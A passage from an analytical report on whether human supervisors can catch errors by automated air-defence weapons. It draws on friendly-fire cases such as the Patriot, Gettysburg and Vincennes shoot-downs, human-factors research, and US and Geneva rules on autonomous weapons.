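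The strike group's staff could also have intervened. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that had been labelled a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing operations for the group, gave no order to halt for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both launches occurred between 11:25 and 11:26, so a faster order might have prevented the second but probably not the first. It could also have protected a third F/A-18, which the cruiser had targeted but did not fire on. Others called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them.

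The new watch lost awareness because it took over with a false picture of the situation, the result of faulty equipment and an incomplete handover in the middle of a battle, and not because of long passive monitoring. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, but that would have helped this watch only if someone had told them which instruments not to trust.

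Unfamiliarity also contributed, as the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a wrong decision strongly enough. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing the combat system's software. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet, so another crew could have been misled by the same lack of IFF signals.

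### USS Vincennes, 1988

In the Gettysburg case, faulty equipment left the crew without much of the correct information, whereas the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct information from their equipment.

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But people in the combat centre reported that it was speeding up and descending towards the ship, and one linked it to a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain authorised the shot about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

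During those minutes, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning sharply at high speed, while its radio operators sent warnings to the aircraft and received no reply. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to unconsciously distort the data. The crew had the altitude, which is level 1 information, but drew the wrong conclusion about what the aircraft was and what it would do.

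The display design made that easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The computers had also given the airliner's track a new number when they combined data from two ships. The system later gave the old number to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This plausibly explains some of the reports of a descent, but it cannot explain all of them.

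Bode and Watts discuss the Vincennes alongside Patriot and argue that automation has left air-defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The Vincennes crew's roles were impossibly complex but not minimal, since the crew had a great deal to do and the captain made the decision to fire. The case is better evidence of overload, and of people fitting data to what they expect, than of passive supervision.

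People make the same kind of mistake without automated weapons. According to CNA, two American A-10 pilots saw orange on a column of vehicles near Basra in March 2003 and wondered whether it marked friendly forces. A controller told them none were nearby, so they decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked. They killed one British soldier and wounded four.

Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the Army's documents on human performance from Patriot's development, even though researchers had discussed the case widely. The Army could have learned from it that having correct data aboard the ship is not enough if people have to piece it together under pressure.

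### Which cases support the out-of-the-loop account

| Case | Who or what fired? | Had the crew been passive? | Was correct information available? | Was there time to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew, acting on the software's label | Unclear | Elsewhere, but little reached the battery | About a minute, by the British account |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The system, once launchers were ready | Probably, at least about aircraft | Yes, from an early-warning aircraft | Before the order, perhaps; seconds afterwards |
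| Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew, on the captain's decision | No | Yes, mixed with faulty data | Probably |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, on the captain's decision | No | Yes, on the ship's own system | A few minutes, during a gun battle |

The F/A-18 shoot-down is the only one of the four that fits the out-of-the-loop account in most respects. The system fired automatically, the operator had not kept track of the aircraft in the area, and the tactical director did not foresee what the batteries would do. But a false or wrong track started the sequence, and commanders had created a confusing combination of settings.

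The Tornado shoot-down supports a narrower claim, that crews trained to trust a system will approve its mistakes. The Gettysburg and Vincennes shoot-downs suggest that crews can still fire on the wrong aircraft even when they are kept busy and make the decision themselves. People approved three of the four engagements, which counts against treating management by consent as a solution.

The laboratory evidence that passive monitoring is harmful does not depend on these accidents. But the accidents cannot show how much passive monitoring contributed to them, because investigators afterwards reconstructed what the crews had known and did not measure it at the time. Each accident also had several causes, and removing any one of them might have saved the aircraft.

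### Why these cases cannot give a rate

In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, which Army investigators called unacceptable. This is the best-known figure from that year, but with so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were also not independent, as that interval assumes, because commanders changed the launcher settings after the first loss and this helped cause the second.

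That range is too wide to help a supervisor decide whether to override the system. If both kinds of error are equally bad, then at the low end of the range the supervisor would need very strong evidence to hold fire, and at the high end would need none.

The rate also depends on what is counted. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which would put the rate at around one in a million or lower. All these figures describe the same two losses. The first helps someone decide whether to trust a launch, and the second helps a pilot decide whether it is safe to fly home.

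None of them measures how well supervisors catch mistakes. That would require the number of wrong engagements that people stopped as well as the number they missed:

share missed = missed / (missed + caught)

The two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003 are not enough to calculate how often crews missed errors, because the rate also depends on how many errors they caught. Crews would have missed 100% of errors if they caught none, but only 10% if they caught 18. Investigators examine every shoot-down, but an operator who cancels a bad engagement may leave no public record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war but gives no count.

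A few successful interventions become famous. Scharre recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles in 1983 because a real first strike would have involved far more. Adding Petrov to a list of accidents would still not show how often interventions fail, since people remember his case because it was extraordinary.

Operational tests could provide a better estimate. Testers know which tracks are friendly, and they can introduce classification errors on purpose and count how many the crew stop. The results would still depend on how realistic the test was and whether the crew expected trouble, but they would include the successes that accident reports leave out.

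## Ways to keep operators able to intervene

The four shoot-downs had different causes, so a measure that might have prevented one could have done nothing for another. Giving operators more to do may help a supervisor who has stopped following the aircraft, but not a crew whose identification equipment has failed. Practice and settings chosen beforehand take no time during an engagement, whereas anything an operator has to read or discuss then uses up seconds.

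### Giving the task back from time to time

If monitoring a machine for a long time makes people stop checking it, doing its task by hand for a while might get them to start again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. They used the kind of flight simulation that Parasuraman's group had used to study complacency, in which software monitors the gauges and sometimes misses a fault.

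In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, one group had to monitor the gauges without the software for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many faults had to do this. Everyone else had the software throughout. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the faults that the software missed. After the ten minutes of manual monitoring, the first two groups caught significantly more of them than the people who had used the software throughout.

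*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research, includes figures from an experiment with the same design and 18 participants. Before the manual period, participants caught about 35% of the failures. The collection gives the benefit afterwards as "about 62%", which could mean the new detection rate or the relative improvement. A 62% relative improvement would raise the detection rate from 35% to 57%, so on either reading participants still missed about four failures in ten.

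The benefit faded with time, but in a follow-up study, returning the gauges twice, after 40 and 70 minutes, kept detection higher. Experienced pilots also improved, from a higher starting point.

It is less clear why the manual period helped. It may have restored people's involvement in the task, or it may have reminded them what a fault looks like and how often one occurs. If the second explanation is right, manual periods would be less useful in air defence, where ten minutes of manual work would rarely reveal a fault.

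On a quiet watch, a console could hide its labels for ten minutes while the operator classified ordinary air traffic, then show where its labels differed from the operator's. This would exercise comprehension as well as skill, but it should not happen too often. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people performed worse the more often a task switched between them and the computer. Preliminary results suggested that performance suffered less when people chose when to switch.

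### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much it does in response to events, the operator's performance or bodily signals such as heart rate. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator within a band of "proper" workload. The automation takes on work when the operator is busy and gives it back when things are quiet. In principle this solves the conflict between relieving overload and preventing passive monitoring, because it does each at a different time.

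Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive automation with 16 young adults, who supervised a drone and a ground robot on simulated five-minute missions. They also had to notice when a unit's icon moved on a map. In some missions, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the person had noticed too few of the movements by then.

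In the second half of the mission, people noticed 57.8% of the movements with adaptive help, 42.9% with fixed help and 22.6% with none. They also reported the lowest workload with adaptive help, although they answered questions about the situation no better than with fixed help.

Adaptive help's advantage over fixed help is hard to explain, because people received almost identical help in both. The software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed ones. The experiment is stronger evidence that taking a task away from busy people frees their attention than that the help should adapt to them. It also measured only whether people noticed movements on a map, so it didn't test whether they caught the software's mistakes.

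Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved safety and the handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) and reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). Johnson pooled the two comparisons, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from adapting rather than from having any automation. Systems that responded to the operator's state did best, and those that responded to poor performance did worst. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

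Adaptation also gives a supervisor something else to track. Before the F/A-18 shoot-down in 2003, the Patriot tactical director had apparently lost track of a firing mode that people had set, and a mode that changes by itself would be even easier to lose track of. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous tasks. The aviators understood the situation much better when they could choose whether to hand over a task than when the system forced the change. A weapons console could also suggest a change and wait for the supervisor to agree. But people are poor judges of their own awareness, so the supervisor who most needs the change may decline it, and in a 15-second engagement even the suggestion is a distraction.

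### Showing what the machine sees and plans

Designers call a display transparent if it lets the operator understand what the machine is doing and why. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a widely used scheme with three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first covers the machine's current state and proposed action, the second its reasons, and the third its predicted outcome and how uncertain that is. On an air-defence console, the three levels might read "firing at track 12 in nine seconds", "descending fast, no identification reply" and "interception in 26 seconds, possible friendly aircraft".

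Transparency mainly counters passive processing. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants used three displays, which showed the plans alone, with reasons, or with both reasons and uncertainty.

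People performed better with the more transparent displays, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. According to Bhaskara, showing reasons raised the rate at which people accepted good advice by 11%, to 87%. Also showing uncertainty raised it to 89%, which was not a significant further gain.

Those two rates are for good advice, but a weapons supervisor's job is to reject bad advice. People also have a reason to read the software's explanations when it is wrong in three missions out of eight, and they might stop reading them if it were wrong in one mission in 50.

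Showing operators more information does not always help. Bhaskara reviewed five sets of experiments and found that in some of them people did worse with the fullest displays. In a convoy task by Wright and colleagues, the fullest display added the time of each report, and people seem to have been unsure what to make of it. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, which improved when the display showed the system's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. Later reviews have generally linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload.

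In the experiment reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with a more transparent display decided sooner but checked the automation less. This saves time if the advice is right, but it could make people more likely to accept a wrong label. When the stakes were high, people checked more, reported a higher workload and were better at rejecting wrong advice.

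The Army aviators had the opposite experience to Mercado's participants. Continuously displaying the automation's state and reasons increased their workload, and Vogl and colleagues concluded that it also reduced their comprehension and projection (levels 2 and 3). The workload result is clearer than the awareness result, because Vogl and colleagues also credit the transparent display with better projection in part of their report. The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. Mercado's participants were choosing between two plans, and the reasons were about that choice. The aviators had four tasks to do at once, and the explanations competed with those tasks for attention.

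### Whether transparency is a "free lunch"

Chris Wickens, one of the researchers behind the lumberjack effect, thinks transparency can make failures easier to handle without giving up the benefits of automation. The NASA lecture *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes two ways to restore lost awareness. Designers can automate less, which keeps people involved but loses some speed and accuracy. Or they can keep the automation and show people the raw data it uses, which Wickens calls a possible "free lunch".

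The lecture describes a test with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. Software advised them how to keep aircraft apart, and worked perfectly until it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, so they could see heights at a glance. These participants did slightly better in routine work and had better situation awareness, and their performance fell much less when the software first failed.

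For that task, transparency does seem to have helped without a drawback. But besides explaining the software's advice, the side view gave controllers a visual display of height, which their ordinary radar display lacked and which they needed to spot the mistake. Wickens also acknowledged that the experiment did not include failures of simpler automation, so it could not show whether transparency removes the extra harm that failures cause when more is automated.

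An accurate explanation of the Tornado's label could still have misled the crew, because the aircraft really was descending and had not answered the identification signal. Displaying independent evidence, such as the flight schedule or a neighbouring radar's track, would have been more likely to expose the error. On the USS Vincennes, a simple graph of the airliner's height might have shown that it was climbing.

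A transparent display also has to save more time than it takes to read. In the earlier illustrative engagement, a supervisor with a median decision time of 12 seconds had a 64% chance of deciding before launch at 15 seconds. A display that cut the median to nine seconds would raise that chance to 80%, but one that added three seconds of reading would lower it to 50%. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, note that time pressure can make people use decision aids less accurately, so results from unhurried tasks may not apply to hurried ones. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain AI add complexity, which can weaken human control.

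One compromise is to leave out the reasons when time is short. Bhaskara notes that the researchers who devised the three-level scheme thought an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. This information would help a supervisor foresee the launch, but not judge whether the target was hostile.

### Flagging doubtful tracks before the decision to fire

An early alert helps the supervisor notice a problem sooner. Classification software can score each possible label and flag a track when the top two scores are almost equal, when sensors disagree, or when the track behaves in a way the software's designers didn't plan for. The supervisor then hears "check track 12" soon after detection, instead of discovering the problem when the system announces a launch. In the illustrative engagement, starting ten seconds late would cut the chance of deciding before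 launch from 64% to 7%.

Designers can also grade the alert, using one signal for a possible problem and another for a likely one. Laboratory research suggests that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

The alert also produces false alarms. Suppose again that the system engages 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are friendly, and that it flags 80% of the friendly tracks and 10% of the hostile ones. It would then produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about one flagged track in seven would be friendly. A more sensitive alert might flag 95% of the friendly tracks and 30% of the hostile ones, but then only about one flagged track in 16 would be friendly. In a raid of 40 missiles, this alert would produce about a dozen false flags at once.

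Even an alert that is usually false can be useful. With the first setting, a flag raises the chance that a track is friendly from 2% to 14%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the supervisor can then justify a veto with further evidence that is about six times as likely if the track is friendly as if it is hostile. Without the flag, that evidence would have to be 49 times as likely.

The alert helps the supervisor catch the errors the software flags, but it makes the others harder to catch. Only four of the 886 unflagged tracks are friendly, so to justify vetoing one, the supervisor would need evidence more than 220 times as likely to come from a friendly track as from a non-friendly one. The software mislabelled these four aircraft with confidence, which is how brittle systems tend to fail.

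### Training and crew practice

Wickens argues that people respond worst to the first failure because it is totally unexpected. Training can at least ensure that the first failure an operator faces happens in a simulator. Instructors would introduce faults without warning into routine exercises, and vary them so that crews do not learn only a few. Such exercises address both complacency and fading skill, and take no time during an engagement.

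However, crews who train on many hard cases may learn to expect too many friendly tracks. If one track in five in the simulator is friendly, a supervisor who expects that rate would veto an attack on evidence only four times as likely to come from a friendly track as from a hostile one. If the true rate were one in 50, that supervisor would hold fire against too many real attackers. Instructors can use many hard cases to teach crews how to read the evidence, but they also need to run realistic watches in which almost every target is hostile.

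John Hawley's work on Patriot suggests a deeper limit to training, since crews in operational tests still made errors when events departed from the script. Simulators are also scripted, so they rarely reproduce extreme cases that nobody has imagined. Few instructors before the war would have thought of the circumstances that combined to cause the F/A-18 loss. Puscas adds that weapons that continue to learn will require new kinds of training, because crews must keep updating their understanding of the system.

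Hawley also found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Longer postings would address this by giving operators more time to learn a system's weak spots and the normal air traffic in their area. But experience alone would not preserve their skills, since recent practice mattered more than total hours among airline pilots.

A crew can also assign one member to question the tactical picture, to counter automation bias and the reluctance to contradict a commander. Investigators found that this kind of backup was missing on the USS Gettysburg. The evidence comes from accident reports, and nobody has measured how many mistaken engagements such a person would prevent.

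The challenger needs information that differs from everyone else's, such as the list of aircraft still in the air, and the authority to order a halt. The best time to use both is before an engagement. On the Gettysburg, someone with that list could have corrected the new watch's belief that all the friendly aircraft had landed. After the ship began firing, the strike group's staff did not order a halt in time, although one of them had seen signs of the mistake.

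### Changing what happens by default

Designers and commanders can decide what the weapon does when the supervisor is not ready, instead of trying to make the supervisor faster or better informed. The weapon could fire automatically at clear threats but hold fire on doubtful tracks until someone approves. It would then not fire on a doubtful track just because the supervisor was distracted or ran out of time.

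The 1,000 engagements illustrate the drawbacks of this. Suppose the supervisor takes a median of 18 seconds to decide and is always right, the system otherwise fires after 15 seconds, and the first alert setting determines which tracks are doubtful.

| Rule | Friendly aircraft fired on, of 20 | Attackers not yet engaged after 15 seconds, of 980 | After 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unless vetoed | 12 | 0 | 0 |
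| Require consent for flagged tracks only | 2 or 3 | About 60 | About 20 |
| Require consent for every track | 0 | About 600 | About 190 |

Requiring consent for flagged tracks prevents most of the wrong shots and delays far fewer interceptors than requiring it for every track. But if a ship has only 30 seconds to launch, about 20 attackers still get through without being fired on, and one may be enough to sink it. If the flags caught only half of the friendly tracks, the system would fire on about six friendly aircraft instead of two or three. A real supervisor would also make some wrong decisions, and would fall behind if several flags came at once.

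A simpler rule would require operator consent for everything except a narrow class of threats, such as ballistic missiles, which are easy to identify and leave little time for approval. But the weapon's own software may classify the targets. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that allowed automatic fire at all missiles would not have protected it.

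Designers could base the rule on measurements instead of labels, for example by allowing automatic fire only at tracks moving faster than any aircraft can fly. That would have excluded the Tornado, but it might not have stopped a launch at a false track like the one reported before the F/A-18 loss. Commanders can also restrict automatic fire to certain places and times, as some proposed legal limits would require.

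The strictest default, holding fire until someone approves, can make a weapon useless. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval before firing. The rule did no harm only because no more missiles came, which a commander could not have counted on.

### How the measures compare

The time in the last column decides which measures can still help once an engagement has begun.

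| Measure | Cause addressed | Strength of evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic manual work | Complacency, passive processing and perhaps fading skill | Moderate: repeated experiments, including some with pilots, but with frequent faults | About ten minutes at a time, on a quiet watch |
| Adaptive automation | Overload and passive monitoring | Moderate for workload, weak for catching errors | Probably minutes, so too slow for one engagement |
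| Explanations of the machine's reasons | Passive processing | Mixed: better decisions in some tasks, higher workload in others | Seconds of reading |
| Independent data on the target | Automation bias and missing information | Promising, but mainly from one air traffic task | A glance if the display is simple |
| Early flags on doubtful tracks | Late detection | Weak for weapons, and dependent on the false-alarm rate | Most of the veto window, so the flag must come soon after detection |
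| Varied, unannounced failures in training | Complacency and fading skill | Indirect, from flying and driving | Hours of regular practice beforehand |
| Longer postings | Inexperience | Weak: no direct test | Years beforehand |
| A crew member who challenges the picture | Automation bias and poor teamwork | Weak: accident reports only | Minutes beforehand, or several seconds during an engagement |
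| Consent for doubtful tracks | Too little time to veto | Strong in logic, but untested in size | None to hold fire, but each approval delays a shot at a real attacker |

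## What rules on autonomous weapons expect of the supervisor

Armed forces can decide for themselves whether to adopt most of these measures. The main rules on autonomous weapons call for people to be able to stop the weapons, but set no standard for how quickly or how often a supervisor must recognise a mistake.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A captain who decides when to switch a ship's defences to automatic may therefore have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody considers individual targets. Human Rights Watch criticised the directive for leaving key terms ambiguous.

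The requirements for the console are more concrete. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and make clear which actions the system will take and which it leaves to them. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met this standard might have reminded the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

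The services must certify that operators are trained and must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

None of these rules sets a minimum standard of performance for the supervisor. A weapon could have a clear display, a working stop button and a certified crew, and still give the crew only six seconds to tell a missile from a returning jet.

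Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Supervisors have the least time and the most targets during such attacks. The exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing rules and go through ordinary procurement. The exemption makes sense where almost everything approaching is a missile, but less sense where friendly aircraft are also flying. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

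The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Pentagon to update this text by early September and review it every year after that. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, although an unpublished one may exist.

The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It sets no time limit either, so an operator who could correct a fault only after the first wrong shot might still count as having control.

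Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on such rules in July. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. Incident reports would be useful if they included wrong engagements that operators stopped, because public records of shoot-downs omit these.

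### The Geneva text

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a report setting out the elements of possible rules. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarises these elements.

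The group's text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in. It leaves out weapons for which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

| Subject | American directive (2023) | Geneva expert group (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Responsible human command and control |
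| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Deactivation or neutralisation where feasible |
| Limits on use | The time and area that commander and operator intend | Suitable limits on scale, types of target, duration and area |
| The operator's understanding | Clear displays, feedback and training | Measures against automation bias |
| Legal force | Binding within the Pentagon, with waivers | None of its own |

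In air defence, a government could use the words "where feasible" to argue that stopping an engagement is not feasible when a missile is six seconds away, and the requirement would then lapse where intervention is hardest. Diplomatic documents seldom deal with the psychology of operators, but this one names automation bias. Measures against that bias, such as training crews to question labels, still do little for an operator who hasn't noticed the track.

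The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, complained that the group had only restated general principles of that law and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's members endorsed these elements at a meeting that began on 16 November. They told the expert group to produce an "instrument" but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it is also due to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

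Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could apply at once and amend as technology changed. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if forces used them properly.

Negotiations over the text ran into the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome a setback. The final wording goes slightly further than the group's previous task, which was to list elements for an instrument, not write one.

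The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted to urge the treaty's members to begin negotiations. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine, including China, abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from the middle of the conference. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

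The existing law of war applies in the meantime, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. It does not specify how much of that work a supervisor must be able to do during an engagement. Researchers and campaigners have proposed four answers.

### Keeping someone who can halt fire

Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's original 2012 directive, values the supervisor mainly as someone who can stop a faulty weapon from repeating its mistake. Different people tend to make different mistakes, but every copy of a weapon's software has the same flaw, so a situation that causes one battery to err may cause all of them to err at once.

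Suppose a faulty battery holds 16 interceptors and fires one at a friendly aircraft every two minutes. A supervisor who takes five minutes to recognise the pattern would stop the battery after three shots and prevent the other 13. Recognising a pattern over five minutes is much easier than vetoing the first shot in 15 seconds, and the evidence on takeovers gives more reason to expect the supervisor to succeed.

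The weakness of this argument is that the first engagement may cause the whole disaster, as it did for Iran Air Flight 655. A halt also requires somebody to learn that the shots were wrong. A crew that believes it has destroyed three missiles has no reason to stop and may become more confident in the system.

Scharre's argument is therefore strongest when errors repeat and are reported quickly. It justifies keeping a way to halt fire, preferably with someone outside the crew able to order the halt, but it does not show that a supervisor's presence makes a weapon safe to switch on.

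### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran some of the drone experiments on consent and exception, doubts that people can reliably supervise such weapons in real time. Her 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* proposes relying less on the operator and more on tests a weapon must pass before use. People also choose wrong targets, especially when they are tired or rushed, so insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths if a machine demonstrably does better at a particular task.

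This position takes the human-factors evidence most seriously, but it asks a great deal of the tests. If a weapon makes errors independently with probability *p* in each trial, the number of error-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below a chosen limit is

n ≈ 3 / p

Testers would need about 3,000 realistic encounters without a mistake to show that a weapon attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the friendly aircraft it meets, or about 4,700 encounters with one mistake. Simulations can provide this many encounters cheaply, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate, and an enemy will look for others. A software update may also invalidate the results, so the Pentagon's directive requires further testing after changes.

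Situations that testers fail to imagine will often surprise supervisors too, as Cummings could reply, but a supervisor may have information that the weapon lacks. Certification also works only if the people using the weapon act on its results. The Army failed to act on Patriot's test results before 2003.

One way to combine the two views is to certify the crew and weapon together, so that claims about human supervision are tested like any other part of the system. The directive comes close, since it requires senior officials to verify before fielding that a weapon's interfaces and training have been "demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. But it sets no error rate, and it exempts supervised local defence from that review.

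### Setting limits in advance

The ICRC would have people exercise much of their control before the engagement. In 2021, it recommended limits on what an autonomous weapon may target, how long and over what area it may operate, how many attacks it may make, and in what situations it may be used, for example only where there are no civilians. It also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict.

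The ICRC reasons from the commander's duty to judge whether an attack is lawful. A commander who doesn't know roughly what a weapon will hit, or when and where, cannot make that judgement. Tight limits on the weapon's use make the outcome more predictable, and a commander can set them with hours to think and a staff to consult. The ICRC still wants a supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off, but its approach does not depend on that person succeeding every time.

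Limits work best when the force using the weapon chooses the time and place, as it usually does when attacking, but in defence the enemy chooses them. A ship that allowed automatic fire for only 20 minutes a day would be unprotected the rest of the time, and one that allowed it only in empty airspace could not use it near the shipping it was protecting. A commander would have to loosen the limits enough to allow fire at the likely threats, which might also allow fire at a friendly aircraft.

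Limits on area and time are more reliable than limits on types of target, because a clock and a position fix can enforce them even when the weapon's software misclassifies an object. They can still fail, for example if an enemy jams satellite navigation, but that failure is separate from errors in identifying targets.

### Prohibiting what nobody can control

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that requires human control over the use of force and bans weapons that do not allow it. Human Rights Watch, a member, reported in 2023 that dozens of states had shown interest in such a treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

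The argument for a ban is partly moral, since the campaign objects to a machine reducing a person to data and then deciding whether to kill. It is also that if nobody knows whether a supervisor can catch a weapon's errors, civilians bear the risk of those errors so that the armed forces can act faster. A ban puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the weapon.

The scope of such a ban would depend on what counted as control. If control meant a good chance of catching each wrong shot, the evidence on takeovers suggests that many existing ship and base defences would fail, including some that have saved their crews. If a commander's decision to switch a system on were enough, nearly every system would pass. The proposed treaty could avoid part of this problem by treating weapons aimed at people differently from weapons aimed at missiles, but it would still need a standard of control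 for the second group.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A drone that can find and attack targets on its own may look the same as one that waits for approval, so an inspector would have to examine its software and be sure that nobody would change it afterwards. The states most likely to build such weapons could decline to join the treaty.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned them before any army had used them and had 111 member states by May 2026. The precedent is imperfect because blinding lasers had limited military value, whereas drones are now used for much of the fighting in Ukraine. Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one without Russia and the United States, as the sponsors of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. Such a treaty might put pressure on the states outside it, but it would not directly change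 how their crews supervise weapons.

### Whether practice has already lowered the standard

All four positions assume that governments have yet to settle the standard of human control. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air-defence practice has already done much to settle it. They say a norm about what is acceptable can grow out of what armed forces repeatedly do, without anyone writing it down or debating it in public.

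Over several decades, armed forces added automation to air defence to keep up with faster missiles. Each step looked like a technical improvement but left operators with less to decide and less time to decide it. Governments accepted the result as adequate supervision. When diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in the 2010s, many treated these older systems as uncontroversial. A designer of a new weapon can now cite them as precedent for treating a person with a screen and a few seconds as adequate supervision.

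Bode and Watts think meaningful control over a particular attack requires the operator to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, to have a sufficient grasp of the situation, and to be able to question the system's choice instead of simply trusting it. The second requirement is close to situation awareness. Questioning the system's choice also takes time, and better training cannot give the operator more time once a missile is on its way.

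The American directive offers some support for their argument. It exempts supervised air defence from the review that other autonomous weapons must pass, which suggests that the Pentagon considers this use familiar and acceptable. But the exemption may reflect the value of defending a crew against missiles more than confidence in the supervisors' performance.

It is harder to show that the standard has fallen than that it is low. The survey of 28 air-defence systems relies on public information about what the machines can do, and it does not measure how well crews supervised them, now or 40 years ago. Crews with less automation also shot down friendly aircraft. The survey does show that automation spread through air defence without a public decision about how much an operator should understand, and a government that cites these systems as proof of human control has not addressed that question.

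### The moral crumple zone

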